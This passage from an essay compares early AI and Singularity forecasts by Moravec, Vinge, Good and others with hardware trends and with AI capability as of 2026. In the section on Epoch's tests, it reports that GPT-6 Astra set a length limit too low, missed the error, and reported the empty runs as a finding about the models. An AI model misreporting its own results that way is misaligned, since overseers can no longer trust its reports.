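Over the 40 years, the computing power a dollar could buy grew nearly 800 million times, doubling every 16 months on average. The comparison overstates the computing power in the last two rows, since a graphics card is not a whole computer and reaches its top speed only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces. Even a large correction for this would change the average doubling time by only a month or two, as would any plausible change in prices between 2025 and 2026. Moravec's figure of 18 months was very close, while Solomonoff expected a thousandfold increase by 2025.

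The pace has varied. Between the 2016 card and the 2025 card, computing power per dollar grew only three and a half times, which means it took almost five years to double. Newer chips have gained more on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks computing trends, found that graphics cards' computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. A forecaster who used Moravec's 18-month doubling time today would probably be too optimistic.

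Most of Moravec's predictions did well as forecasts of hardware. The 1976 forecast was badly wrong. A million PDP-10s amount to 10^12 operations a second, which at the Cray's price would have cost about $15 billion in 1986, not $1 million. The 1978 trend, which implied the same capacity for $1 million in 2003, was almost exactly right, as the Macintosh cluster shows. That cluster also supplied the 10^13 operations a second of *Mind Children* for less than $10 million, several years before 2010. The $1,000 version came about ten years early, when Microsoft began selling a games console with 12 trillion operations a second for $499 in November 2020. The hardware to match Waltz's much larger estimate of the brain is late, and the graphics cards alone would still have cost over $40 million in 2025.

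The amount of computing in Solomonoff's brain-equivalent machine, which he priced at $10 million, cost about a cent in 2025. Repeating his calculation with a halving time of 16 months puts the infinity point in about 2003. Replacing his low estimate of the brain's computing power with Moravec's 10^13 operations moves it to about 2020. The infinity point did not occur in either year. Both calculations assume that the program is ready when the hardware is.

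### Whether hardware is enough

An early reader of Moravec's 1976 essay made this objection within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The comments survive among the computer files of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, who presumably wrote them. The reader doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted, and called Moravec's claim to know brute-force solutions for most AI problems "simply false".

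The comments also propose a test. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one does, but takes longer. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to analyse one picture as fully as a person does. He had already used several times that much computer time. If he knew how to do such an analysis by brute force, he could demonstrate it on a single picture.

Moravec had no such program, so the test was fair, and it shows that speed was not the only thing missing. His better argument was that faster computers help people find the program, because researchers avoid whole families of ideas when each trial takes hours or days. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI with aviation, where people learned the finer points of lift after they had engines strong enough to get poor designs off the ground.

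Moravec has turned out to be largely right about this, for a reason that neither man's arithmetic included. Today's AI systems learn, and learning takes far more computing than running the finished system. Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024 whose details are public, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and performs about two operations with each of them for every word or piece of a word. Processing 50 of these a second takes 4 × 10^13 operations a second, which falls between Moravec's two estimates for a brain. Training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A PDP-10 would have needed about a trillion years to do that, so nobody could have demonstrated this method in 1976, even slowly.

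Waltz came closest to accounting for training when he allowed time for a machine to learn, as a child does. But 20 years at 10^13 operations a second comes to 6 × 10^21 operations, about one six-thousandth of the computation used to train Llama. Forecasters who use the method now usually estimate the computation needed for training as well. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute about the report, gives Cotra's results as a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

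The price curve is most defensible as a way to estimate the earliest possible date. Solomonoff wrote that to emulate the brain's behaviour "we must have at least its computing capacity". McCarthy disputed even that, since he thought the computers of 1976 might be sufficient if programmed well enough. His view cannot be refuted in principle, because a pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, and nobody has proved that conversation or science has no similar shortcut.

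The methods that have worked so far, however, do need a minimum amount of computing, and prices show when it became affordable. These estimates assume that a buyer runs a machine at full speed for five years and pays nothing for electricity. Training Llama 3.1 would have cost more than $3,000 trillion in 1985 at the Cray 2's price, about $140 billion in 2004 at the Macintosh cluster's price, and about $5 million with the graphics cards of 2025.

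## Vinge's later dates, from "soon" to 2005–2030

Vinge did not base a forecast on the growth of computing power until 1993, 27 years after "Bookworm, Run!" came out. Before that, the years in his work came from the settings of his stories, and when he first wrote about the Singularity as a real event, he said only that it would come "soon".

### A stolen film and a slow mind

The magazine *If* published "The Accomplice" in April 1967. Its narrator, Bob Royce, runs a computer company in San Diego, where someone has stolen 70 hours on the best machine, worth $4 million. The thefts began after an audit in 1992 and went unnoticed for a year, so the story takes place in 1993. The thief is Howard Prentice, a painter in his nineties who earned a doctorate in mathematics late in life because he wanted to make films without a studio. He and his wife spent thirty years painting landscapes and expressionless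 faces and filling volumes with numbered sketches of the body in motion. The computer combined these into a four-hour animated version of *The Lord of the Rings*. Royce is about to ruin Prentice when he realises most films now cost over $10 million, and goes into the movie business instead.

SF Encyclopedia calls the story "a remarkable piece of sf Prediction", and its date was close. *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature film, opened in November 1995. But Vinge, in a later note quoted by Kirkus Reviews, called the story a "most irritating combination of embarrassing gaffes and neat insights". Among the gaffes, Royce commutes by aircar and NASA is about to launch a probe to Alpha Centauri, yet a powerful computer is still a rare, huge machine that senior staff share through terminals.

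The story also contains a hardware forecast. "On the basis of past progress", Prentice bets that computers as good as the one he used will sell for under $10,000 within five years, while Royce expects to wait at least eight. At the story's prices, a full year on the machine would cost $500 million, and the price would have to halve about every four months to fall to $10,000 in five years. Prentice says that scarcity inflates the price, so the machine itself may be much cheaper. Vinge had the idea of a price trend but no measured rate. Moravec published the same kind of reasoning with figures nine years later.

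Vinge set "Bookworm, Run!" in 1984 and "The Accomplice" in 1993, but neither year was his estimate for superhuman intelligence. The two settings would contradict each other if they were forecasts. "Bookworm, Run!" ends with the first amplified humans about to change the world beyond recognition, while people in "The Accomplice" are no cleverer than before and worry about the cost of computer time.

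Vinge's 1981 novella "True Names" is closer to the Singularity. Its hackers meet in a virtual world on a computer network, and one of them, the Mailman, wants to rule the real world. He answers only after long delays because he is a program without enough hardware to think at human speed. In his 1993 essay, Vinge cited the story as an example of a mind running slowly on inadequate hardware, a possibility he thought far-fetched. If it worked, a computer with a thousandth of the brain's capacity could support a mind, but would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking. A thinking machine could then arrive before the year when hardware matches the brain, though it would think more slowly than people.

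### The 1982 panel and the *Omni* article

Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview, *Vernor Vinge*, that he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The other panellists included Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, but that events after superhuman AI would be impossible to understand. He thought that only the term itself had made a special difference, since the ideas had been around since the 1950s.

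Moravec, whom Vinge met at the conference, accepted all of Vinge's idea except the word "Singularity". *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), which includes a 2008 interview, reports that Moravec argued the change would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". His objection makes it hard to date the Singularity by when people stop understanding events, because those who enhance their own minds might never reach that point, while others might reach it early. Vinge later forecast the arrival of the first greater-than-human intelligence, which has the same date for everyone.

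By his own accounts, Vinge gave no year on the panel. The article that followed, in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, was a single page of about 900 words. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes from the article, he wrote that we will "soon" create intelligences greater than our own.

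Vinge advised that a story set more than a century ahead needs an intervening nuclear war, which implies a rough limit. If only a war could keep the world of 2083 intelligible, then without one the Singularity should have come by that year. But Vinge was explaining a difficulty for novelists, and the limit is so loose that a reader in 1983 could have taken "soon" to mean ten years or eighty.

### A war that postpones the Singularity

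Vinge took his own advice in his next two novels. Both depend on the "bobble", an impenetrable spherical field that stops time inside it. In *The Peace War* (1984), the group that controls the bobbles uses them to end the world's governments, then suppresses advanced technology for half a century. War and plague have meanwhile killed most of the population. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who travelled into the future inside bobbles come out after 50 million years to find the Earth empty. Everyone else disappeared in the 23rd century. Kirkus Reviews described this in 1986 as a sudden and inexplicable vanishing that the novel calls the Singularity. The travellers argue about whether humanity died or became something greater.

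The novel does give a sense of acceleration. People who left in the early 23rd century had learned to distil antimatter from the Sun, and others who left only two years later find such projects boring. The review *Murder in deep time* (2009) credits the book with introducing the idea of the Singularity. Many readers did meet the idea there, but the *Omni* article had come out three years earlier.

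This does not mean that Vinge expected the Singularity in the 23rd century. He told Blaschke that he liked stories on a grand scale, with interplanetary or interstellar empires, but had come to think that such empires would probably belong to an age after human beings. One of the "obvious work-arounds" was "an incredibly big disaster" that sends technology back to a level the author can still describe. Vinge used the war to make room for a story about people. If the late date is a forecast, then so is the war, and without the war the Singularity would come earlier. The plot gives no way to work out how much earlier, because the war removed most of the researchers as well as holding back the survivors.

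In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge solved the same problem without delaying the Singularity. He made superhuman intelligence physically impossible in some regions of the galaxy, including ours, so he could set a story with recognisable human characters tens of thousands of years in the future. In the Lightspeed interview, he called this a "magical assumption".

### "Within thirty years"

Vinge finally gave a date at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. He began his paper by saying that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A few paragraphs later he made the stronger claim that the intelligence itself would arrive within the thirty years, which meant by March 2023 if counted from the symposium.

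He added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, a lead time of 12 to 37 years with a midpoint in late 2017. Later he wrote that he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests he privately had about 2013 in mind.

Vinge gave calendar years in response to Charles Platt, who had complained to him privately that enthusiasts kept making thirty-year predictions. Vinge called the fault "relative-time ambiguity". "Within thirty years" meant by 1993 when said in 1963 and by 2023 when said in 1993, but nothing in the phrase shows that the earlier prediction failed. Platt was broadly right about the history, although the best-known forecasters had predicted shorter periods than he suggested. Simon had allowed twenty years in 1960, and Good had allowed 24 in 1970.

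For evidence, Vinge relied on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children*. He gave no doubling time or estimate of the brain's capacity, so readers could not recalculate his dates from the paper alone. He came closest to deriving them in his account of a workshop that Thinking Machines, Waltz's employer, held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain, which gives 2002 to 2032. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, falls within that.

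But the workshop's range was for hardware, and Vinge expected the programming to take longer. His range for superhuman intelligence is almost the same as the workshop's, though it should have been later to allow for the programming.

He could have defended this by pointing to his other routes. Besides an intelligent computer, he listed large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He thought having several routes was a reason for confidence. If each of the four had a 40 per cent chance of success by 2030 and they were independent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But Vinge wrote that the first three all depended largely on better hardware. If hardware stalled, all three could fail together, so having four routes justifies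 less confidence than it would if they were independent.

Vinge's alternatives to AI were also vaguer. He expected that sending 100 bits a second directly into the brain would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". But he did not say how anyone would recognise when a network and its users had become a superhuman mind, so a forecaster could hardly date it.

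### What would stop it

Vinge's forecast was conditional. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer program could amount to a mind, and some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If any of them were right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". If hardware kept improving at a steady rate, underestimating the brain would only postpone the date. But Vinge thought that engineers would eventually need intelligent machines to help them design better hardware, so without such machines the improvement would level off. In that case, he expected signs of the slowdown in the early 2000s, and the result would be a golden age with impressive technology but no further progress.

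Vinge did not think that governments could stop the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such a military and economic advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This is a reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but a much shorter delay could still make his 25-year range wrong. In *The Peace War*, Vinge himself had imagined an authority that held technology back for fifty years.

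Vinge also suggested signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace increasingly high-level work and eventually cause true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He thought new ideas had taken decades to reach the general public when he started writing in the 1960s, but seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might only be losing his imagination as he aged. These signs would help people judge whether the forecast was on course, but he gave no amounts or dates for them.

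### Hanson's criticism

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised the first sustained debate about the forecast, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and a two-week discussion followed on a mailing list.

Hanson's main contribution, a post called *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was about speed. He pointed out that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear sometime in the next billion years. Vinge's more radical claim was that it would appear within decades and then transform the world within a few years. Vinge had supported the second part of this claim with an analogy. Evolution adapts animals by trial and error in the real world, people adapt much faster because they can try things out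 in their heads, and machines would do the same faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the brains or computers doing the thinking run faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. He also noted that computers had become vastly faster in the 20th century without much change in the rate of economic growth.

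The first objection shows that progress can accelerate for other reasons, such as a larger population or better communication, but not that faster minds wouldn't accelerate it. Vinge can also answer the second objection, because computers had taken over only part of the work. If calculation takes up a quarter of a research project, a computer that does it instantly makes the whole project only a third faster, because people still do the rest at their old speed. A machine that did all the thinking would remove that limit, but it would still have to wait for experiments and factories. Hanson was right that Vinge had never said how much faster progress would become for a given increase in the speed of thought.

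In the 2008 interview with Orban, Vinge still said that a transition lasting about a hundred hours was frightening but not implausible, although most of his friends disagreed. He mentioned Slammer, a computer worm that he remembered spreading to nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about twenty minutes. The example shows how fast a finished program can copy itself across a network, but this copying did not require any new inventions.

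The criticism has little bearing on the range of 2005 to 2030, since it concerns what happens after the first superhuman mind arrives. Hanson did, however, have a rival date for rapid change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) models economic growth since 10,000 BC as having two modes. In the slow mode, the return that people demand for postponing consumption limits investment, and in the fast mode the only limit is the world's total wealth. Historical trends suggested a switch around 2150. A new technology could bring the switch forward only by making even the worst investment that people still fund far more profitable. Hanson was dating an economic change, so both men could be right if superhuman machines were slow to produce economic returns. But if such machines quickly transformed the economy, as Vinge expected, the old growth trend would be a poor guide to the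 date.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his reply to the commentators of 1998, Vinge described the Singularity as one scenario among several, though one of the likelier ones. He then imagined that it was 2050, the Singularity had not happened, and he had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was a law he had made up, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness.

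If the effectiveness of software equals the number of zeros in the computer's power, a computer with a power of 1,000 runs software with an effectiveness of 3. Reaching 6 requires a power of a million, and reaching 12 requires a trillion. If power doubles every 18 months, the first doubling in effectiveness takes 15 years, the second 30 and the third 60. This is the reverse of hyperbolic growth, and under it hardware would pass the brain on schedule while software fell further behind. Vinge stressed that he was not claiming the law was true, and that it had no precise meaning until somebody could measure the effectiveness of software.

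He offered a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on designing large systems step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years (2008 to 2013) people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals. His guess about methods was good, because in 2012 a neural network trained on examples won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and such networks soon became the main method in much of AI.

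Vinge developed the pessimistic scenario in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He supposed that nobody ever works out how to write the software, and sketched several possible futures, including a return to nuclear confrontation, a long and gentle golden age, and a cycle of civilisations collapsing and recovering. He told Lightspeed that he was very proud of the talk, because anyone with an idea about the future should also work out plausibly why it might be wrong. The scenario was also the background to his 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, whose characters remember our time as an age of failed dreams.

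The talk was an exercise, and Vinge did not withdraw his forecast in it. A year later he told Orban that progress towards the Singularity had gone on "without too many great surprises". He did not change the dates then, and the range ends in 2030, four years from now.

### The evidence behind 1984 and 2005–2030

| Work | Date | Event | What determined the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bookworm, Run!", 1966 | 1984 | A chimpanzee thinks with a computer's help | The setting of the story |
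| "The Accomplice", 1967 | 1993 | One artist makes a film by computer | The setting of the story |
| *Omni* article, 1983 | "Soon" | Intelligences greater than human | No stated calculation |
| *Marooned in Realtime*, 1986 | 23rd century | Humanity disappears | A war that the plot required |
| Essay, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Intelligences greater than human | The hardware trend and Vinge's judgement |

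Vinge admitted in his 2001 notes that he had been ignorant of computers, so no fact about them could have led him to move his story from 1984 to 1990, and the plot would have worked just as well in another year. The range he gave in 1993 depends on facts, because a higher estimate of the brain's power or slower progress in chips would make the hardware date later.

The range was also common among people who built large computers, as the majority view at the 1992 workshop shows, whereas hardly anyone in the mid-1960s expected a brain link to amplify a mind by 1984. But Vinge extrapolated only the hardware part of his forecast from a measured trend. He had no such trend for software, and his confidence that one of the four routes would succeed by 2030 was a judgement, though a much better informed one than he could have made at school.

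He later became warier of such curves. He told Lightspeed that Moore's law is an observation about the past "turned around as an extrapolation about the future", and that people keep using models they know are unworkable because "they give such definite answers".

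## How the early dates compare with what happened

Most of the years these forecasters named have passed. The 1978 date was clearly wrong, but the later dates are harder to judge because the best AI systems of December 2026 do some intellectual work that no human had managed, yet fall short of a competent employee at other work.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with checkable answers, the best score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent in September. According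 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the hardest part.

The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length reached three hours in April 2026, and Todd expects it to reach about six hours by the end of the year. The same models finish many tasks that would take a person a day or more, though less reliably.

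AI research matters most to Good's argument because his explosion starts when machines take over the design of machines, and they now do a growing share of that work. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki regarded GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A scale is more suitable than a yes or no because machines are taking over the work piece by piece.

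Other work shows how far these systems are from Good's definition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of capability, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82 per cent and 65 per cent respectively.

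An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". The best score was 65 per cent, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count as a failure because an employer would send back every one of those pieces of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the length limit too low for them to finish their answers. It missed this mistake and reported the 22 per cent of runs that returned nothing as a finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

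Results are similar for freelance work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare AI agents' work with what paid professionals delivered for the same projects. The best agent, running Anthropic's earlier Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test came out.

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass *all* the intellectual activities of any person, so a single activity in which people do better, such as the cluttered chart, is enough to rule a machine out. Human-level AI is a much lower bar. Most adults would fail Epoch's test, so a machine's failure is little evidence that it falls short of human level. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the bar at matching most experts in most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and calls Fable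 5.2 "almost" there. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model did not identify either problem until he complained.

If the best models almost match experts at work done on a computer, they have probably reached or nearly reached the level of an ordinary adult at the same work. The scoring below therefore dates human-level AI to the mid-2020s, give or take a few years, and treats the ultraintelligent machine as not having arrived.

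### The forecasts by event

The table groups forecasts by the event each forecaster predicted. Forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware have their own group because such hardware is a precondition for AI, not AI itself.

| Author and year | Event | Date or range | Lead time (years) | Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958 | Human-level AI: a really useful artificial brain | 1978 (1972 to 1988) | 20 | Guess | Passed and wrong |
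| Simon, 1960 | Human-level AI: machines able to do any work | 1980 | 20 | Guess | Passed and wrong |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Human-level AI: a score above 150 in an IQ test | 1990 | 26 | Pooled guesses | Passed and wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 | Human-level AI: the problem "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 | 25 to 30 | Guess | Passed and wrong |
| *Life*, 1970 | Human-level AI | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 | Quotation that Minsky denied | Passed and wrong |
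| Michie's poll, 1972 | Human-level AI | Median about 2014 | About 42 | Poll | Median passed and wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Human-level AI in several fields | 1994 to 2048 | 9 to 63 | Guess | Open, or arguably met |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress | 1978 | 16 | Guess | Passed and wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of 2000 | 35 | Guess | Passed without the event |
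| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 | Guess | Passed and wrong |
| Vinge, 1983 | Greater-than-human intelligence | "Soon" | None | None stated | Too vague to score |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Hardware trend and judgement | Still open |
| Moravec, 1976 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1 million | 1986 | 10 | Price trend | Passed and wrong |
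| Moravec, 1978 | The same for $10 million | About 2000 | 22 | Price trend | Passed and about right |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same for $10 million, then for $1,000 | Before 2010, then 2030 | 22 and 42 | Price trend | Both arrived early |
| Waltz, 1988 | The same for $20 million, with a larger estimate of the brain | 2012, or 2017 with memory | 24 and 29 | Price trend | Passed and wrong |
| Licklider, 1960 | Amplification: close partnership with computers | About 1965 | 5 | Judgement | About three years late |
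| RAND panels, 1964 | Amplification: a brain link that extends intelligence | 2010 and 2020 | 46 and 56 | Pooled guesses | Passed and wrong |
| Vinge, 1966 | Amplification: a chimpanzee linked to a computer | 1984 | 18 | Setting of a story | Not a forecast |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Infinite population | 13 November 2026 | 66 | Fitted curve | Passed and wrong |
| Stine, 1961 | Near-infinite speed | 1982 | 21 | Trend curve | Passed and wrong |
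| Solomonoff, 1985 | Infinite value for machine research | 2036 | 51 | Equations with guessed inputs | Still open |

Von Foerster predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. His error range extends to the middle of 2032, but the population cannot become infinite in the remaining six years.

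The forecasts that proved accurate concern hardware or, in Licklider's case, a development only five years away. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a simple explicit model usually predicts better than an expert's unaided judgement, and the table supports this for hardware. But Moravec's curve predicted only the price of computing, and any date for AI still depended on his opinion that cheap computing would lead to it.

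The predictions also differ in how close they are to being fulfilled. Simon's machines were to do *any* work, including laying bricks and digging foundations. Mollick's definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, so on a literal reading Simon's forecast remains unfulfilled 46 years after its date. The RAND panel's machine only had to answer printed questions, which is well within the reach of present models.

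### Dates that are still open

Vinge's range ends in 2030, four years from now, but his bolder "within thirty years" expired in March 2023. It is less clear what would count as success by 2030. Vinge meant an intelligence that drives events beyond human foresight, so a machine that only beats mathematicians at open problems would not qualify. The chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 was also superhuman in one field, and nobody took that for the Singularity.

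People can still foresee AI progress fairly well over a year or two. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025, described in detail how AI would develop up to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and they raised this to about 75 per cent in July. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. These errors are small for a forecast of something so new, and they would be hard to explain if events had already passed Vinge's horizon.

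Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that, at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. That would make Vinge's prediction correct with a year or so to spare. They expect a somewhat later date because the supply of computing power and researchers will probably grow more slowly, at least before counting any help from AI.

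Solomonoff's infinity point of 2036 is still in the future, but it assumes a project that spends only $10 million a year from 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd. If one per cent of this, $1 billion, paid for machines that do AI research, R in Solomonoff's equations would be 10 instead of 0.1, and the wait for infinity would shrink from 11 years to about 19 months. With a start in 2025, the infinity point would have come in the summer of 2026. The 2036 date therefore holds only with the original budget, which the industry has far exceeded, or with different equations.

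Two of the most cautious early opinions have held up better than the famous ones. In Michie's 1972 poll, the largest group, 42 per cent, expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. If it arrived in the mid-2020s, they were narrowly right. In the 1958 lecture where he guessed 20 years, Good also thought it "odds on" that someone would build a useful artificial brain within a century. Arguably, someone already has, about three decades before the 2058 deadline.

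### The year, the stated uncertainty and the mechanism

A forecaster can get the year wrong and still have been honest about the uncertainty, or have understood how the singularity would come about. Good's predictions are the best test of both, because he gave date ranges as well as reasons.

His dates were far too early. If the language models of the 2020s count as the "really useful artificial brain" he predicted in 1958, it took about 65 years, more than three times his estimate.

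His ranges were also far too narrow, despite his hedging. In 1958 he allowed for a factor of one and a half either way, or 30 years at most, and the true wait is more than double that. If he meant the range to be right about two times in three, as scientists often do, and his proportional errors followed a bell curve, the chance of a delay as long as the real one was about one in 500. In 1970 he predicted the ultraintelligent machine for 1994, give or take ten years, and it is already 32 years late, more than three times the margin.

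By Gordon and Helmer's rule of thumb, the RAND panel's members would have been 90 per cent confident of the IQ machine by about 2011. No machine of 2011 could have read such a test for itself and scored 150, but a wait of 47 years was much closer to the truth than Good's upper limit of 30. Vinge's range is wide enough that it has not yet been proved wrong, and it is the most useful of the remaining predictions because it is narrow enough to be tested.

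Good deserves much more credit for his account of the mechanism. His 1965 sketch of an "ultraparallel" machine that learns its concepts through training describes today's neural networks better than it describes STUDENT or any other famous program of the 1960s. He also expected people to have machines design better machines, which is now partly happening.

He was also wrong about the mechanism. He expected engineers to match a lizard, then a baby, then Newton, but machines have reached research mathematics before anyone has built an artificial lizard. Armstrong and colleagues describe the general pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in which abstract reasoning takes little computing power but movement and perception take a great deal. Good's idea of a "critical size", below which an artificial brain would hardly be useful, has not held up either. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from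 systems that still fail Epoch's test, so machines became useful well before they excelled in every area.

Moravec's 1988 book gave a date of about 2028, which now looks like a very good guess for human-level AI. He based it on when a $1,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations a second, the speed he thought human-level AI would need. But the systems that come close to human level were not developed on $1,000 computers. A machine of that speed would need about 120,000 years to do the computation used to train Llama 3.1. Moravec greatly underestimated both how much computing AI would require and how much money people would spend on it. These mistakes pushed the date in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out.

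To help expose this sort of luck, Armstrong and colleagues propose asking whether a forecaster's model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes fairly well, since it is hard to think of anything that would have broken it short of the collapse of industrial civilisation or perhaps the loss of free markets. Moravec's choice of budget fails, because he would have kept a larger sum and named an earlier year if his funders had been generous in the 1970s. Von Foerster's curve also fails, because its date depends on when the Industrial Revolution happened to begin.

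### Claims that such forecasts follow a pattern

Critics of AI forecasting often claim that forecasters always place the event about twenty years away. The main evidence comes from a 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for MIRI, searched the online literature for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline.

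The dates showed no sign of converging. With dates beyond 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of all the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, and this cluster appeared both among forecasts that had already failed and among those whose dates had not yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts did no better than amateurs is doubtful, because they appear to have mixed up which predictors were experts.

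The early forecasts fit the twenty-year pattern quite well. Good's three central dates and Simon's all lay between 16 and 24 years ahead. A likely reason is that readers care about a date twenty years away, but few will hold the forecaster to it when it arrives. Twenty years is also about as far ahead as people can imagine their own field changing before they have to admit that they don't know.

The pattern is a good reason to think that such dates carry little information, but it does not show that AI is always more than twenty years away. Someone who predicts AI "in twenty years" every year will be wrong until twenty years before it arrives, and then will be right. The pattern does not indicate which year that is.

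A more cynical claim is that people predict the event will happen just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In the strongest version of the claim, forecasters expect AI to arrive just soon enough to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for it in their data.

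Anecdotes can easily seem to support the law, because a forecaster of about forty who says "twenty years" is naming a date within a normal lifetime, whatever the motive. If the law held, forecasters would also shorten their lead times as they aged, but Moravec lengthened his from 10 years at age 27 to 40 years at 39, and Good lengthened his from 20 years at 42 to 24 at 53. Solomonoff, at about 59, calculated an infinity point for the year in which he would have turned 110. Minsky did say in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", but he gave no sign of having calculated this.

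These few cases prove little, and the larger collection adds few forecasts from the same period. Muehlhauser sorted a version of it with 65 forecasts and found only five from before 1971, all by early AI scientists, and three from between 1971 and 1992. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasts date from after 1992, so any pattern in the whole collection mostly describes people writing decades after Good and Simon.

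Five failed forecasts are also weak evidence about a generation's skill at forecasting. If each forecaster had a 40 per cent chance of being right, and the forecasts were independent, all five would still fail about one time in thirteen. The actual forecasts were far from independent, because the early researchers knew one another and drew on the same few programs. The three later forecasts, by Moravec and Waltz, are even weaker evidence, because they all used the same method.

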